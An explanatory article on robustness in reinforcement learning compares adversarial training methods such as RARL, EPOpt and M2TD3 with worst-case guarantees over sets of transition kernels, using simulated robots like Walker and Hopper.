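# Robustness to changed environment dynamics in reinforcement learning: training against an adversary compared with guarantees over sets of transition kernels

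## What counts as robustness to changed environment dynamics?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Much of the learning takes place in simulation, since trials on real machines are expensive. The program is then used in an environment that behaves somewhat differently from the simulated one. For example, the floor may have less grip, the robot may be carrying a load, or a joint may have worn. The learned behaviour is robust to changed dynamics if it still earns a good reward in the new environment without further training.

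The survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Moos, Hansel and colleagues, 2022) defines robustness as "the ability to cope with variations or uncertainty of one's environment", and adds that researchers pursue it with respect to specific uncertainties, such as varying physical parameters. This qualification matters most because no behaviour withstands every change (a walking robot cannot walk if the floor disappears). A claim of robustness is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the changes it covers.

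Researchers pursue this goal with two families of methods. In adversarial training, a second learner or a search procedure alters the environment during training to lower the program's reward. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning starts with an explicit set of possible environments and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward in the worst of them. Under suitable assumptions, it provides a guarantee, meaning a proved lower bound on reward for every environment in the set.

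### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the program, or agent, picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to the next state s'. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines the process by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and below 1, and the transition kernel P(s' | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state after action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

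A policy π is the agent's rule for acting. For each state it gives a probability to each action. The expected return of a policy is the average, over all the chance in the policy and in the environment, of the discounted sum of rewards:

J(π, P) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Discounting makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the return lies between 0 and 100.

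J depends on the policy and the kernel. Ordinary reinforcement learning holds the kernel fixed and searches for a better policy. Robustness concerns the case where the policy stays fixed and the kernel changes, which may lower the return.

### From masses and friction to transition kernels

Engineers usually think in terms of physical quantities such as mass and friction rather than transition kernels, and a simulator links the two. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a suite of test problems for robust reinforcement learning, includes Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with a torso, thighs, legs and feet. Seventeen numbers describe the positions and velocities of its parts, and an action consists of six torques, one for each hinge. A physics engine computes the next posture from the current posture and the torques.

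That computation also uses environment parameters, which are quantities outside the state and action, such as the friction of the ground and the masses of the torso and thigh. With a heavier torso, the engine computes a different next posture from the same current posture and the same six torques. A full list of parameter values therefore fixes a transition kernel, which is the engine's response to every action in every state.

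For a pendulum the dependence fits on one line. Morimoto and Doya, in the conference version of *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to swing up a pendulum that obeys

m l² φ″ = −μ φ′ + m g l sin φ + T

where φ is the angle from upright, T the torque that the controller applies, m the mass, l the length, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration of gravity. Divide both sides by m l². Tripling the mass leaves gravity's contribution to the acceleration unchanged and cuts the torque's contribution to a third. A controller that has learned how hard to push a one-kilogram pendulum pushes a three-kilogram one much too weakly, although nothing in its own rule has changed.

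Each list of values gives one kernel, so a set of lists gives a set of kernels. *Learning Robust Options* (2018) provides a small example. It draws five pole lengths between 0.5 and 5 metres and puts each into the equations for a cart that balances a pole, which gives five transition functions. Zouitine and colleagues vary three parameters in the hardest version of the Walker environment. Friction ranges from 0.1 to 4.0 (reference value 0.7), torso mass from 0.1 to 5.0 (reference value 3.53), and thigh mass from 0.1 to 6.0 (reference value 3.93), and each combination of values within these ranges gives a kernel.

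Most conceivable transition kernels do not correspond to any point in the box of friction and mass values. For example, a loose hinge or a slight delay in the torque at a joint changes how Walker responds, and no choice of friction and the two masses reproduces that change.

### The worst case over a set

The nominal kernel is that of the training environment, or the one that somebody has estimated from data. For Walker it is the kernel at the reference values. The uncertainty set, here U, is the set of kernels against which the policy is supposed to be robust. The designer can describe it by parameter ranges, as above, or as all kernels within a chosen distance of the nominal one. The worst-case return of a policy is the lowest expected return that it gets from any kernel in U. A robust Markov decision process is a decision problem that ranks policies by this number, so that the aim becomes

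max over π of min over P in U of J(π, P)

In Iyengar's technical report *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), the decision maker first commits to a policy, and an imagined adversary then observes it and picks the most damaging transition probabilities. Because the adversary moves second, the worst kernel depends on the policy. For example, a slippery floor may be worst for a policy that takes long strides, while a heavy torso may be worst for one that takes short strides. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) points out that the worst kernel is a regular transition kernel, so any standard learning algorithm could train on it if one could find it.

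Some invented returns for two gaits on three floors make the criterion concrete.

| | Friction 0.1 | Friction 0.7 (nominal) | Friction 2.0 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 150 | 1,000 | 950 | 700 | 150 |
| Careful gait | 600 | 700 | 650 | 650 | 600 |

Training only on the nominal floor favours the fast gait. Domain randomization, the common practice of training on parameters drawn at random from fixed ranges, also favours the fast gait because it optimises the average. Only the worst-case criterion favours the careful gait, which scores 300 points lower than the fast one on the nominal floor.

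Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the set. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent, and prefers to average over the set. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to how much power the designer gives the adversary. Too little power leaves the policy unprepared for changes it meets in deployment, while too much makes it prepare for situations that will not arise. The charge of pessimism is fair against a badly chosen set but weaker against the worst-case criterion itself, because an average hides failures like the fast gait's collapse on the slippery floor.

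### Changed dynamics, false readings and tampering

A robot can also fail because its sensors give wrong readings, which is a different problem from changed dynamics. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust learning algorithms with a common set of tests, formally separates the two. A dynamics shift changes the distribution of the next state for the same state and executed action, while an observation shift changes the policy's input. If Walker steps onto ice, its body moves differently, which is a dynamics shift. When a sensor reports a tilt that is not there, the physics is unchanged, but the policy reacts to a posture the robot is not in. The mathematics also differs, because a plain Markov decision process assumes that the agent knows the true state, and under an observation shift it no longer does.

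Corrupted actions are harder to classify. Suppose a worn motor delivers only part of the torque that the policy commands. From the agent's side, the same command now leads to a different next state, so one can describe the fault as a changed kernel. Both *RobustRLlib* and Moos and colleagues nevertheless treat action shifts as a separate category.

Most changes in dynamics are unintentional. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) mentions temperature and friction that fluctuate after deployment, and transition functions that engineers estimated from limited experience. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) discuss this "reality gap" between simulator and world alongside deliberate attacks, in which someone perturbs the inputs or the environment to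 mislead the agent.

The word "adversary" tends to blur the distinction between accidental and deliberate changes in dynamics. In the max-min formula, the adversary is a device for computing a minimum and does not imply an enemy. A guarantee over U holds for every kernel in U, whether wear or sabotage produced it. The worst case is more likely under sabotage, because a saboteur looks for the policy's weak point, while a robot subject only to wear may work for years without meeting its worst kernel. A saboteur also has no reason to keep the kernel within the set the designer chose.

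### What a quantified claim must state

A hypothetical claim about Walker is that a policy's expected return is at least 600 for every constant friction between 0.4 and 1.0 and every torso mass between 3.2 and 3.9, with all else as in the simulator. The claim specifies which changes it covers, how large they may be, and what return it guarantees. If any of these were missing, a buyer could not tell under what conditions the policy would work or how well.

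A definition of robustness should specify whether the environment's dynamics can change over time, as well as which parameters can differ. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, distinguish transition probabilities that are chosen once and stay fixed from those that may vary at every step within given limits. A uniformly slippery floor is an example of the first case, and a floor whose grip changes with every footstep is an example of the second. A guarantee for varying probabilities also covers fixed ones, which are a special case, but the converse is not generally true.

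Even the training environment may fall outside the set. The table in *RRLS* lists a reference torso mass of 3.53 for Hopper, a one-legged robot, but an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 3.0. A guarantee for exactly that range would not cover the robot with its reference mass.

The size of a set can be given as a range of masses or as a radius, which is the largest distance from the nominal kernel that the set allows. A radius only has meaning for a specified distance, such as total variation, which Chen, Chi and colleagues use. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose a simplified Walker with finitely many states takes a certain action in a certain posture, and under the nominal kernel it falls at the next step with probability 0.02. With a radius of 0.1, the set may contain kernels under which that probability is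 0.12, but none under which it is 0.2.

A guarantee needs to state a specific, informative lower bound on return. If rewards are never negative, every policy has a return of at least zero under every kernel, so a bound of zero is true but useless. Showing that a policy has the best worst-case return over the set is also not enough, because that return may still be poor. The bound applies to expected return, so individual runs can end well below it.

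Experiments usually offer different evidence, a plot showing that the return holds up as a parameter moves away from its training value. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports such a result for changes in mass. A policy trained only at the nominal mass lost performance when the mass varied, most visibly on a simulated running robot. A policy trained for the worst mass kept a nearly constant return in every environment except Walker. Morimoto and Doya's pendulum experiment compared fewer settings. They trained controllers at a mass of 1.0 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.01, then tested them at 3.0 kilograms and 0.3. The robust controller still swung the pendulum up and the standard one failed, though the standard controller had needed fewer swings at the original values.

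These results are informative, but they cover only particular points. The pendulum test does not show how the policy performs at 3.5 kilograms, or at 2 kilograms with a friction coefficient of 0.5. A finer grid still leaves gaps, though smaller ones. Zouitine and colleagues evaluate policies on a uniform grid over the parameter box, and with three parameters and ten values of each, such a grid already contains 1,000 environments. The lowest return on the grid cannot be below the lowest return in the whole box, so, apart from sampling noise, the measured worst case is either accurate or too optimistic. The error may be large, because a foot that grips at one friction value may slide at a slightly lower one. Turning the grid results into a bound would require proving a limit on how fast the return can drop between neighbouring points, and allowing for the finite number of runs at each.

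A well-documented test can still supply two of the three parts. Each test condition in *RobustRLlib* specifies where the change enters, what it alters, by how much, and how it evolves during a run. The assurance is still missing, because the score is an average over training seeds and evaluation runs under that one condition.

### Two lines of work from 2005

Both approaches are usually traced to journal papers from 2005. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto and Doya (2005) drew on control theory, where engineers had long treated an error in a model as an outside disturbance acting on a correct one. They set a "disturber", which looks for the most harmful input to the system, against an actor that looks for the best control. The disturber is penalized for the size of its input, which keeps it from overwhelming the actor. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) later applied the idea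 to neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*.

The other line of work came from operations research and began with the concern that people estimate transition probabilities from limited data and then plan as if the estimates were exact. Iyengar (2005) attached a set of possible distributions to every state and action and valued each policy by its minimum expected reward over these sets. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) worked on the same problem in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both papers use a robust version of the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of its possible successors.

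The date is a convention, since Morimoto and Doya had already presented their method at a conference, and Iyengar, in a 2002 report, cites work going back to Satia and Lave in 1973, who confined the transition probabilities to a polytope (a region with flat faces). Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with first obtaining the efficient computations, but objects that they had not shown that their recursion gives the true worst-case value.

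## How does training against an adversary that alters the environment work?

In 2017, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* introduced RARL, which extended Morimoto and Doya's disturber to neural networks. Nobody can list every way a real robot will differ from its simulator, so RARL represents the differences as extra forces on the robot's body and trains a second neural network to choose the forces that lower the return most.

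Applying a force can have the same effect as changing a simulator parameter such as friction. A foot slips when it pushes sideways with more than the friction coefficient times the force pressing it down. If that downward force is 40 newtons and the coefficient is 1.0, the limit is 40 newtons. An upward force of 20 newtons on the foot lowers the limit to 20 newtons, the same as reducing the coefficient to 0.5 without lifting the foot. A policy that learns to walk while upward forces pull on its feet therefore gets some practice at walking on a slippery floor, even though the simulator's friction coefficient never changes.

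### The game

RARL calls the policy it wants to improve the protagonist. At each time step the protagonist and the adversary both observe the state. The protagonist chooses its joint torques, the adversary chooses its forces, and the simulator computes the next state from both. The protagonist then receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. Game theorists call such a game zero-sum, because one player gains exactly what the other loses. With π for the protagonist's policy, ν for the adversary's and R(π, ν) for the protagonist's expected return when the two meet, the aim is

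max over π of min over ν of R(π, ν)

This has the same form as the worst-case criterion for a set of kernels, and the two are closely related. If the adversary's policy stays fixed, its forces are simply part of how the environment behaves. The protagonist then faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the kernel

P_ν(s' | s, a) = average of P(s' | s, a, f) over the forces f that ν chooses in state s

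Each adversary policy gives one such kernel, so the permitted adversaries together define an uncertainty set. In RARL this set is implicit, because the designer chooses where and how hard the adversary may push without working out which kernels result.

In theory the game has an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Computing it exactly means solving many small matrix games, at a cost that grows exponentially with the number of available actions. RARL approximates it by alternating between the players:

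1. Give both networks random initial parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the simulator with both players acting, and update the protagonist to raise the return. Repeat this for a set number of updates.
3. Freeze the protagonist. Run the simulator again, and update the adversary to lower the return, also for a set number of updates.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

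The researchers updated each player's policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much a single update can change a policy. Each update requires only the states and that player's own actions and rewards, so another policy-learning algorithm could replace TRPO.

The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist that trains against a frozen adversary can adapt to its particular behavior. Schott and colleagues add that an improving protagonist reaches states that a frozen adversary never saw in training, where the adversary's actions may be ineffective. They report that practitioners typically give the adversary more updates per round than the protagonist. Alternating training can still fail to converge, as the next section discusses.

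### Where the adversary pushes, and how hard

The designer uses knowledge of the machine to choose where the adversary can push it. In the experiments, the adversary could push each of five simulated machines at a few places where a push would matter. The table lists these places and the return of the best policy from each training method without disturbances (plus or minus one standard deviation).

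| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Standard training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum, a pole on a cart | Centre of the pole | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Torso and both feet | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer, three links in a viscous fluid | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Foot | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 |
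| Walker2d, a two-legged walker | Both feet | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |

The strength setting is the largest force the adversary may apply. At zero, RARL reduces to standard training. As the limit rises, the protagonist trains on worse trajectories. Beyond some point, the adversary can always prevent the robot from moving forward, and the protagonist learns nothing. No general rule converts a limit in newtons into a range of friction values or masses, so designers usually find the limit by trial. Schott and colleagues describe the common practice as a grid search, which takes a lot of computation because it trains a new policy at each candidate strength. Some later variants penalise large disturbances, as Morimoto and Doya had done. Others raise the strength when the protagonist is doing well and lower it when the protagonist is doing badly.

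### What the 2017 experiments found

Deep reinforcement learning results vary widely between training runs. On Walker2d, only a small fraction of standard runs produced a stable walk. The researchers therefore trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. On the four harder tasks, the mean return was higher with RARL than with standard training, even with no disturbance at test time. The two methods' best single policies, shown in the table, had much closer returns. RARL's was about 7 per cent higher on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent higher on Walker2d, but about 1 per cent lower on Swimmer and Hopper. Much of RARL's benefit in undisturbed conditions thus came from fewer bad training runs.

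Next, the researchers froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's policies were more robust to these new adversaries, which is unsurprising because they had been trained against adversaries of the same kind.

The tests with changed physics are more informative, since no adversary had altered mass or friction during training. The researchers trained the policies at the standard torso masses (6.36 for HalfCheetah, 3.53 for Hopper and Walker2d) and a pendulum mass of 4.89, then tested them at other masses. They also tested the policies at different friction values, except on the pendulum, where friction has no effect. They left out Swimmer because neither mass nor friction affects it much. When friction changed, the standard policies' return fell sharply, while RARL's policies lost less. When mass and friction both changed on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL's policies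 earned more than the standard ones for most combinations.

These results support the idea that training against an adversary's forces also helps when the environment's parameters change. However, they cover only the tested values, and RARL had an advantage at most combinations of those values but not all.

The researchers also looked at which forces the adversary had learned to apply. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, it pushed the pole further in the direction of the lean. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so that the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have steadied the pole by slowing down. On Hopper, the adversary pushed horizontally against the motion while the foot was in the air. While the foot was on the ground,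 it counteracted gravity and reduced friction.

### Changing the parameters directly

Where designers can name the quantities that are likely to change, they can vary them in the simulator without the detour through forces. Domain randomization does this in the simplest way. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck to a target on a table. At the start of each training episode, they drew a new set of environment parameters and then maximised the average return over all the draws:

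max over π of E[ J(π, P_ω) ], with ω drawn from a fixed distribution

Here ω is the list of parameter values and P_ω is the kernel it produces. The list had 95 entries, including the mass of each link of the arm, the damping of each joint, the puck's mass and friction, the height of the table and the delay between actions. Most entries stayed constant within an episode, but the delay varied from step to step. The list also included sensor noise, which changes the observations rather than the dynamics.

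Their policy had a memory of past states and actions, so it could infer whether the puck was heavy or slippery from its recent movement and adjust its pushes. A policy without memory must use one compromise for all pucks. The policy never received the true parameter values, although the part of the system that estimates returns did during training. The finished policy ran on a real Fetch arm without further training and performed about as well as in simulation.

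The average can still hide a failure in rare conditions, as it did with the fast gait. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) had already proposed a remedy, an algorithm that draws 240 sets of parameters in each round and runs the current policy once with each. It then updates the policy using only the fraction ε of runs with the lowest returns. With ε = 0.1 it learns from the worst 24 runs, and with ε = 1 it learns from all of them, which is domain randomization. The algorithm approximately maximises the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance of the average outcome within the worst fraction of cases.

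Starting with a small ε made learning unstable, because a policy that trains only on its failures mostly learns what to avoid and explores too little to find out what works. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore ran the first 100 rounds with ε = 1 and switched to the smaller value for the last 100. They tested the method on a simulated hopper, varying its torso mass (3 to 9), ground friction (1.5 to 2.5), joint damping and joint inertia. The table shows returns over a grid of these parameters. The 10th percentile is the return that the policy exceeded in 90% of cases.

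| Training | Mean | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All sampled runs (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 20 per cent | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| Worst 10 per cent | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5 per cent | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Varying the parameters at all produced the largest improvement in the mean. Concentrating training on the worst tenth of runs then more than doubled the 10th percentile but lowered the mean by 5 per cent. The 5th percentile rose much less, and narrowing the training to the worst 5 per cent of runs hardly changed it. The hopper therefore still did badly in a small group of conditions, and percentiles don't show how badly it did in the very worst of them.

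EPOpt also ranks individual runs, and a run can go badly because of an unlucky starting position as well as a difficult floor. Some of the worst 24 runs may therefore come from ordinary parameters.

In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 during training and varied only the other three parameters. The policy still worked across a broad range of torso masses, though a narrower one than when training had also varied the mass. As with RARL, training gave some robustness to a change it had not included.

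### A small example with friction

Suppose that a designer has two policies and tests them at three friction values.

| | Friction 1.0 | Friction 0.7 | Friction 0.4 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Policy B | 70 | 68 | 65 | 67.7 | 65 |

Domain randomization with equal chances for the three values selects A, whose average is a little over two points higher. An adversary choosing among the three values picks 0.4 against either policy. A then scores 20 and B scores 65, so adversarial training selects B. Training on the worst third of cases also selects B, as does training on the worst two thirds, where A averages 55 and B averages 66.5.

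Reweighting the training episodes can change the result even without a full adversary. If 40 per cent of the episodes use friction 0.4 and the other two values share the rest equally, A averages 65 and B 67.4. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) builds on this kind of reweighting. Its method trains more often in simulated environments where the current policy does badly, and limits how far the training mix can move from its starting proportions. The paper criticises domain randomization for treating all perturbations equally, and EPOpt-style ensembles for underestimating risk when they are not reweighted towards bad cases. The second criticism applies to EPOpt only at ε = 1, because at smaller values EPOpt does select the bad cases.

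Suppose that the real floor has a friction of 0.2, which was not on the list, and that B earns only 5 there. Choosing B was correct for the three values the adversary could use, but B's minimum of 65 held only over those values. Nobody tested policy A at 0.2, so we don't know whether it would earn more or less than 5. Kim and Sreenath raise the same objection to methods that search over a finite collection of simulated environments, because the worst case may lie between the sampled models.

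### Searching a continuous range

It is easy to check every value in a list of three, but not in a continuous range of friction and masses. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the list with a search. Its algorithm, M2TD3, extends TD3, a standard learning method with two kinds of network, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which picks an action in each state. The critic estimates the return that will follow that action, and training shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimated returns.

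An ordinary critic takes the state s and the action a as inputs. M2TD3's critic also takes the environment parameters ω, so it estimates Q(s, a, ω), the return after action a in state s if the environment has parameters ω. For each recorded step, training moves this estimate towards

r + γ Q(s', π(s'), ω)

where r is the reward received, s' the next state and π(s') the action that the policy would take there. The same ω appears on both sides because Tanabe and colleagues assume that the parameters stay fixed during an episode.

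Such a critic can estimate how the return would change if friction were slightly lower, which an ordinary critic cannot. Its gradient with respect to ω gives a direction in which changing the parameters lowers the current policy's return. M2TD3 moves ω in small steps in that direction while the actor takes small steps to improve its return at the parameters found so far. Because the search uses the critic's gradient, it also works with simulators that don't provide derivatives.

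A gradient-based search for the worst environment parameters can get stuck at a setting that is bad for the policy but not the worst. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidate settings. At each update, it finds the candidate with the lowest estimated return, trains the policy against it, and adjusts that candidate to lower the estimated return further. It replaces a candidate with a random draw if that candidate gets too close to another or is rarely the worst. After an initial period of random sampling, most training episodes use parameters near the candidates.

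The worst value also changes as the policy learns. On the HalfCheetah task with variable friction, it switched during training among 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0. The first and last are the ends of the range, and 0.5 is near the standard setting of 0.4. On a pendulum task, the average worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten, with standard errors of roughly 100.

Tanabe and colleagues compared methods on 19 tasks, each with one to three variable parameters. They trained every method ten times per task and tested each policy at ten evenly spaced values of each parameter, with 30 runs per setting. They used the lowest of the resulting averages as the estimated worst-case return. On this measure, M2TD3 scored higher than RARL on all 19 tasks and higher than domain randomization on 13. However, domain randomization had a higher average return than M2TD3 on 13 tasks. The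 table shows the estimated worst-case return on five tasks with a single variable parameter. The last column is for TD3 trained only at the standard parameter value.

| Task and range | M2TD3 | Domain randomization | RARL, adapted | TD3, standard value only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, friction 0.1 to 4.0 | 2,830 | 2,190 | 90 | 680 |
| Pendulum, pole mass 1 to 31 | 822 | 318 | 153 | 24 |
| HalfCheetah, friction 0.1 to 4.0 | 3,140 | 3,190 | −550 | −340 |
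| Hopper, friction 0.1 to 3.0 | 621 | 528 | 332 | 400 |
| Hopper, friction 0.1 to 2.0 | 2,880 | 3,420 | 510 | 2,840 |

The RARL column should be read with caution because Tanabe and colleagues adapted the method to their setting. Their adversary chose parameter values instead of forces, and they trained with DDPG, a predecessor of TD3. DDPG does not explain the whole gap, since a version of M2TD3 built on DDPG also beat this RARL on every task. On Walker, however, the adapted RARL averaged only 150 over the whole friction range, against 3,120 for plain TD3, so its policies had barely learned to walk on any floor. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that alternating training can fail, but much weaker evidence about how well a successful RARL policy withstands changes. Tanabe and colleagues also tested an adversary that applied forces, as in the original method, and M2TD3 again had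 better worst-case returns.

The two Hopper rows are a real counterpart to the friction example. With friction up to 2.0, even the policies trained at a single value never averaged below 2,840, but with friction up to 3.0 their lowest average was 400. Unless the test grid missed a narrow dip at lower values, these policies collapse somewhere between 2.0 and 3.0, which tests up to 2.0 would not have revealed.

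Searching for the worst case did not help over the narrower range. Return varied little there, so a policy with a good average also had a good minimum, and domain randomization beat M2TD3 on worst-case return, the criterion M2TD3 is designed to maximise. Tanabe and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of max-min optimisation, which can produce a mediocre policy where plain averaging finds a good one.

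### The case for adversarial training

All these methods learn from simulated runs, so they don't need the transition probabilities. For Walker, the kernel would have to give a distribution over 17 continuous numbers for every combination of posture and torques, which can't be written as a table. RARL needs only a simulator that accepts an extra force, and EPOpt and M2TD3 need only one that accepts new parameter values. Schott and colleagues call these access points "levers" and note that simulators often have to be modified to provide them. An adversary that disturbs the agent's own actions doesn't require this modification, but it can imitate fewer kinds of change.

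The approach also scales to humanoid robots. *Keep on Going* (2025) trained an attack policy against controllers for the 29-joint Unitree G1, covering both walking over uneven ground and whole-body movement. The attacker's reward depended only on the robot's stability, and the attacker could observe simulator information that the walking policy did not have. A smoothness condition kept the disturbances from changing more abruptly than real ones would.

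The gains on real designs can be modest. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) tested a two-legged robot under constant pushes to the torso. A policy trained with an adversary stayed up about 15 per cent longer on average than one trained on the same model of the robot without an adversary (9.71 compared with 8.48). Its performance also varied less with the direction of the push.

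Engineers can use what they know about a robot's likely weaknesses to design the adversary. If the feet are the weak point, the adversary can push there. If the main worry is wear in one joint, the adversary can control only that joint's damping. "Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) also suggests giving the adversary powers that no real opponent has, such as suddenly changing mass or friction. Engineers can add such disturbances without deriving new mathematics, which helps explain why the method has spread through robotics.

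Training against an adversary takes extra computation and comes without a proof of robustness. Alternating training requires separate simulator runs for the adversary. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) estimate that this effectively doubles the number of samples in the related problem of corrupted observations. They describe RARL's policies as "empirically robust, though lacking theoretical guarantees".

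## Why does adversarial training not tell us how robust the policy is?

Training against an adversary produces a policy and a record of its returns under attack. Several problems keep this record from being a guarantee of robustness, and fixing one does not fix the others.

### Changes the adversary cannot make

The designer of a RARL adversary decides beforehand where it can push. Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues object in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (2021) that such methods cover only "specific kinds of perturbations that must be specified a priori". If the adversary can push Walker's feet but cannot delay its torques, good training results are no evidence that the policy can handle delays. Kuang, Lu and colleagues add in *Learning Robust Policy Against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2022) that modelling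 a disturbance during training usually requires prior knowledge of it and control of the simulator, and engineers may have neither.

Even an optimal solution to the game guarantees worst-case performance only under shifts that the adversary can produce, as Stanton and colleagues note. Their adversary is more general than RARL's, since it moves the next state a small distance in whichever direction hurts the policy. They tested the trained policies on changes in mass and friction, which the adversary had not changed during training. The policies kept a higher return over a wider range of values on Hopper, Walker2d and a four-legged robot called Ant. The results on HalfCheetah and Humanoid were disappointing, because no single limit on the size of the shift suited all five robots. Robustness to one kind of change can therefore carry over to another, but whether it does has to be tested.

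Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* that performance against an adversary and performance under changed physical parameters can be far apart. Their comparison includes QARL, a variant of RARL that makes the adversary gradually more rational during training. They froze the finished policies, trained a new adversary against them, and called the resulting return worst-case performance. They also measured the average return without an adversary over a grid of changed physical parameters, such as mass and friction.

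| Task | QARL against a new adversary | QARL, average over changed parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 254 | 214 |
| Hopper-Stand | 145 | 93 |
| Cheetah-Run | 293 | 233 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498 | 295 |

On Hopper, returns vary so much between training runs that the difference means little, but on Cartpole it is clear. The policy lost almost nothing to the adversary's pushes, yet its average return over the grid of changed parameters was about 200 points lower, and its worst return on that grid must be at least as low as that average. The figure of 498 may accurately describe how the policy handles pushes, but it is a very poor guide to how the policy would handle a heavier pole.

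### A force limit is not a radius

A guarantee over a set of kernels usually holds within a stated radius, while a designer of adversarial training sets a maximum force for the adversary, and there is no fixed conversion between the two. For example, if a simulator updates a sliding block's velocity every hundredth of a second, a force of 5 newtons changes the velocity of a 1-kilogram block by 0.05 metres per second at each update, and that of a 10-kilogram block by 0.005. If the simulator also adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second, the total variation distance between the next-velocity distributions with and without the force is about 0.38 for the light block and 0.04 for the heavy one.

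Many simulators add no noise. The block's next velocity is then one fixed value if it is pushed and another if it is not, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, however weak the push. The same force of 5 newtons can therefore correspond to a radius of 0.04, 0.38 or 1.

The conversion fails in the other direction too. A radius of 0.1 admits a kernel under which a fast-moving block stops completely one time in ten, but a force of 5 newtons could not stop it in a hundredth of a second. Distances that account for how far the outcome moves suit forces better, but the conversion still depends on the mass, the time step and whatever the robot is touching at that moment.

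An engineer also cannot tell from the limit on an adversary's force which changes in mass a controller will handle badly. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a controller to balance a two-link pendulum on a cart while an adversary pushed the upper link with a force of up to 5. They then removed the adversary and tested every combination of half, normal and double mass for the two links. The controller's average cost stayed below 0.7 in eight of the nine combinations, but rose to 6.17 with a light lower link and a heavy upper one. In that combination, a rival method trained on corrupted actions had an average cost of 1.65.

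### The lowest return found is an upper bound

Suppose that the designer has listed the right kinds of change and is content with a limit in newtons. The remaining task is to find out how badly a finished policy π can do within those limits. With R(π, ν) for its expected return against adversary ν, the number wanted is

m(π) = min over all permitted ν of R(π, ν)

Training produces one particular adversary, ν̂. Since ν̂ is one of the permitted adversaries, the minimum cannot be higher than the return against it:

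R(π, ν̂) ≥ m(π)

The return against the trained adversary, R(π, ν̂), is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case return, m(π), but a guarantee needs a lower bound. The gap between the two returns depends on how good the adversary is, and we cannot know the gap without already knowing m(π).

A weak adversary therefore makes a policy look safer than it is, so a developer who puts less effort into the search will, on average, report a higher worst-case return. If the adversary has learned nothing and applies no force, the measured worst case is the undisturbed return. Weak adversaries can also reverse a comparison. Suppose policy A has a true worst-case return of 300 and policy B has one of 500. If the adversary's training stalls against A and lowers its return only to 650, but goes well against B and lowers its return to 550, A scores higher in the test even though B is more robust.

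Searching for more adversaries helps, because the lowest return over several of them is a tighter upper bound on the worst-case return than the return against just one. An adversary can also refute a claim. If a policy is said never to average below 600 and an adversary within the limits holds it to 550, the claim is false, provided the testers ran enough episodes to rule out chance. Failing to get below 600 in ten attempts would not prove the claim.

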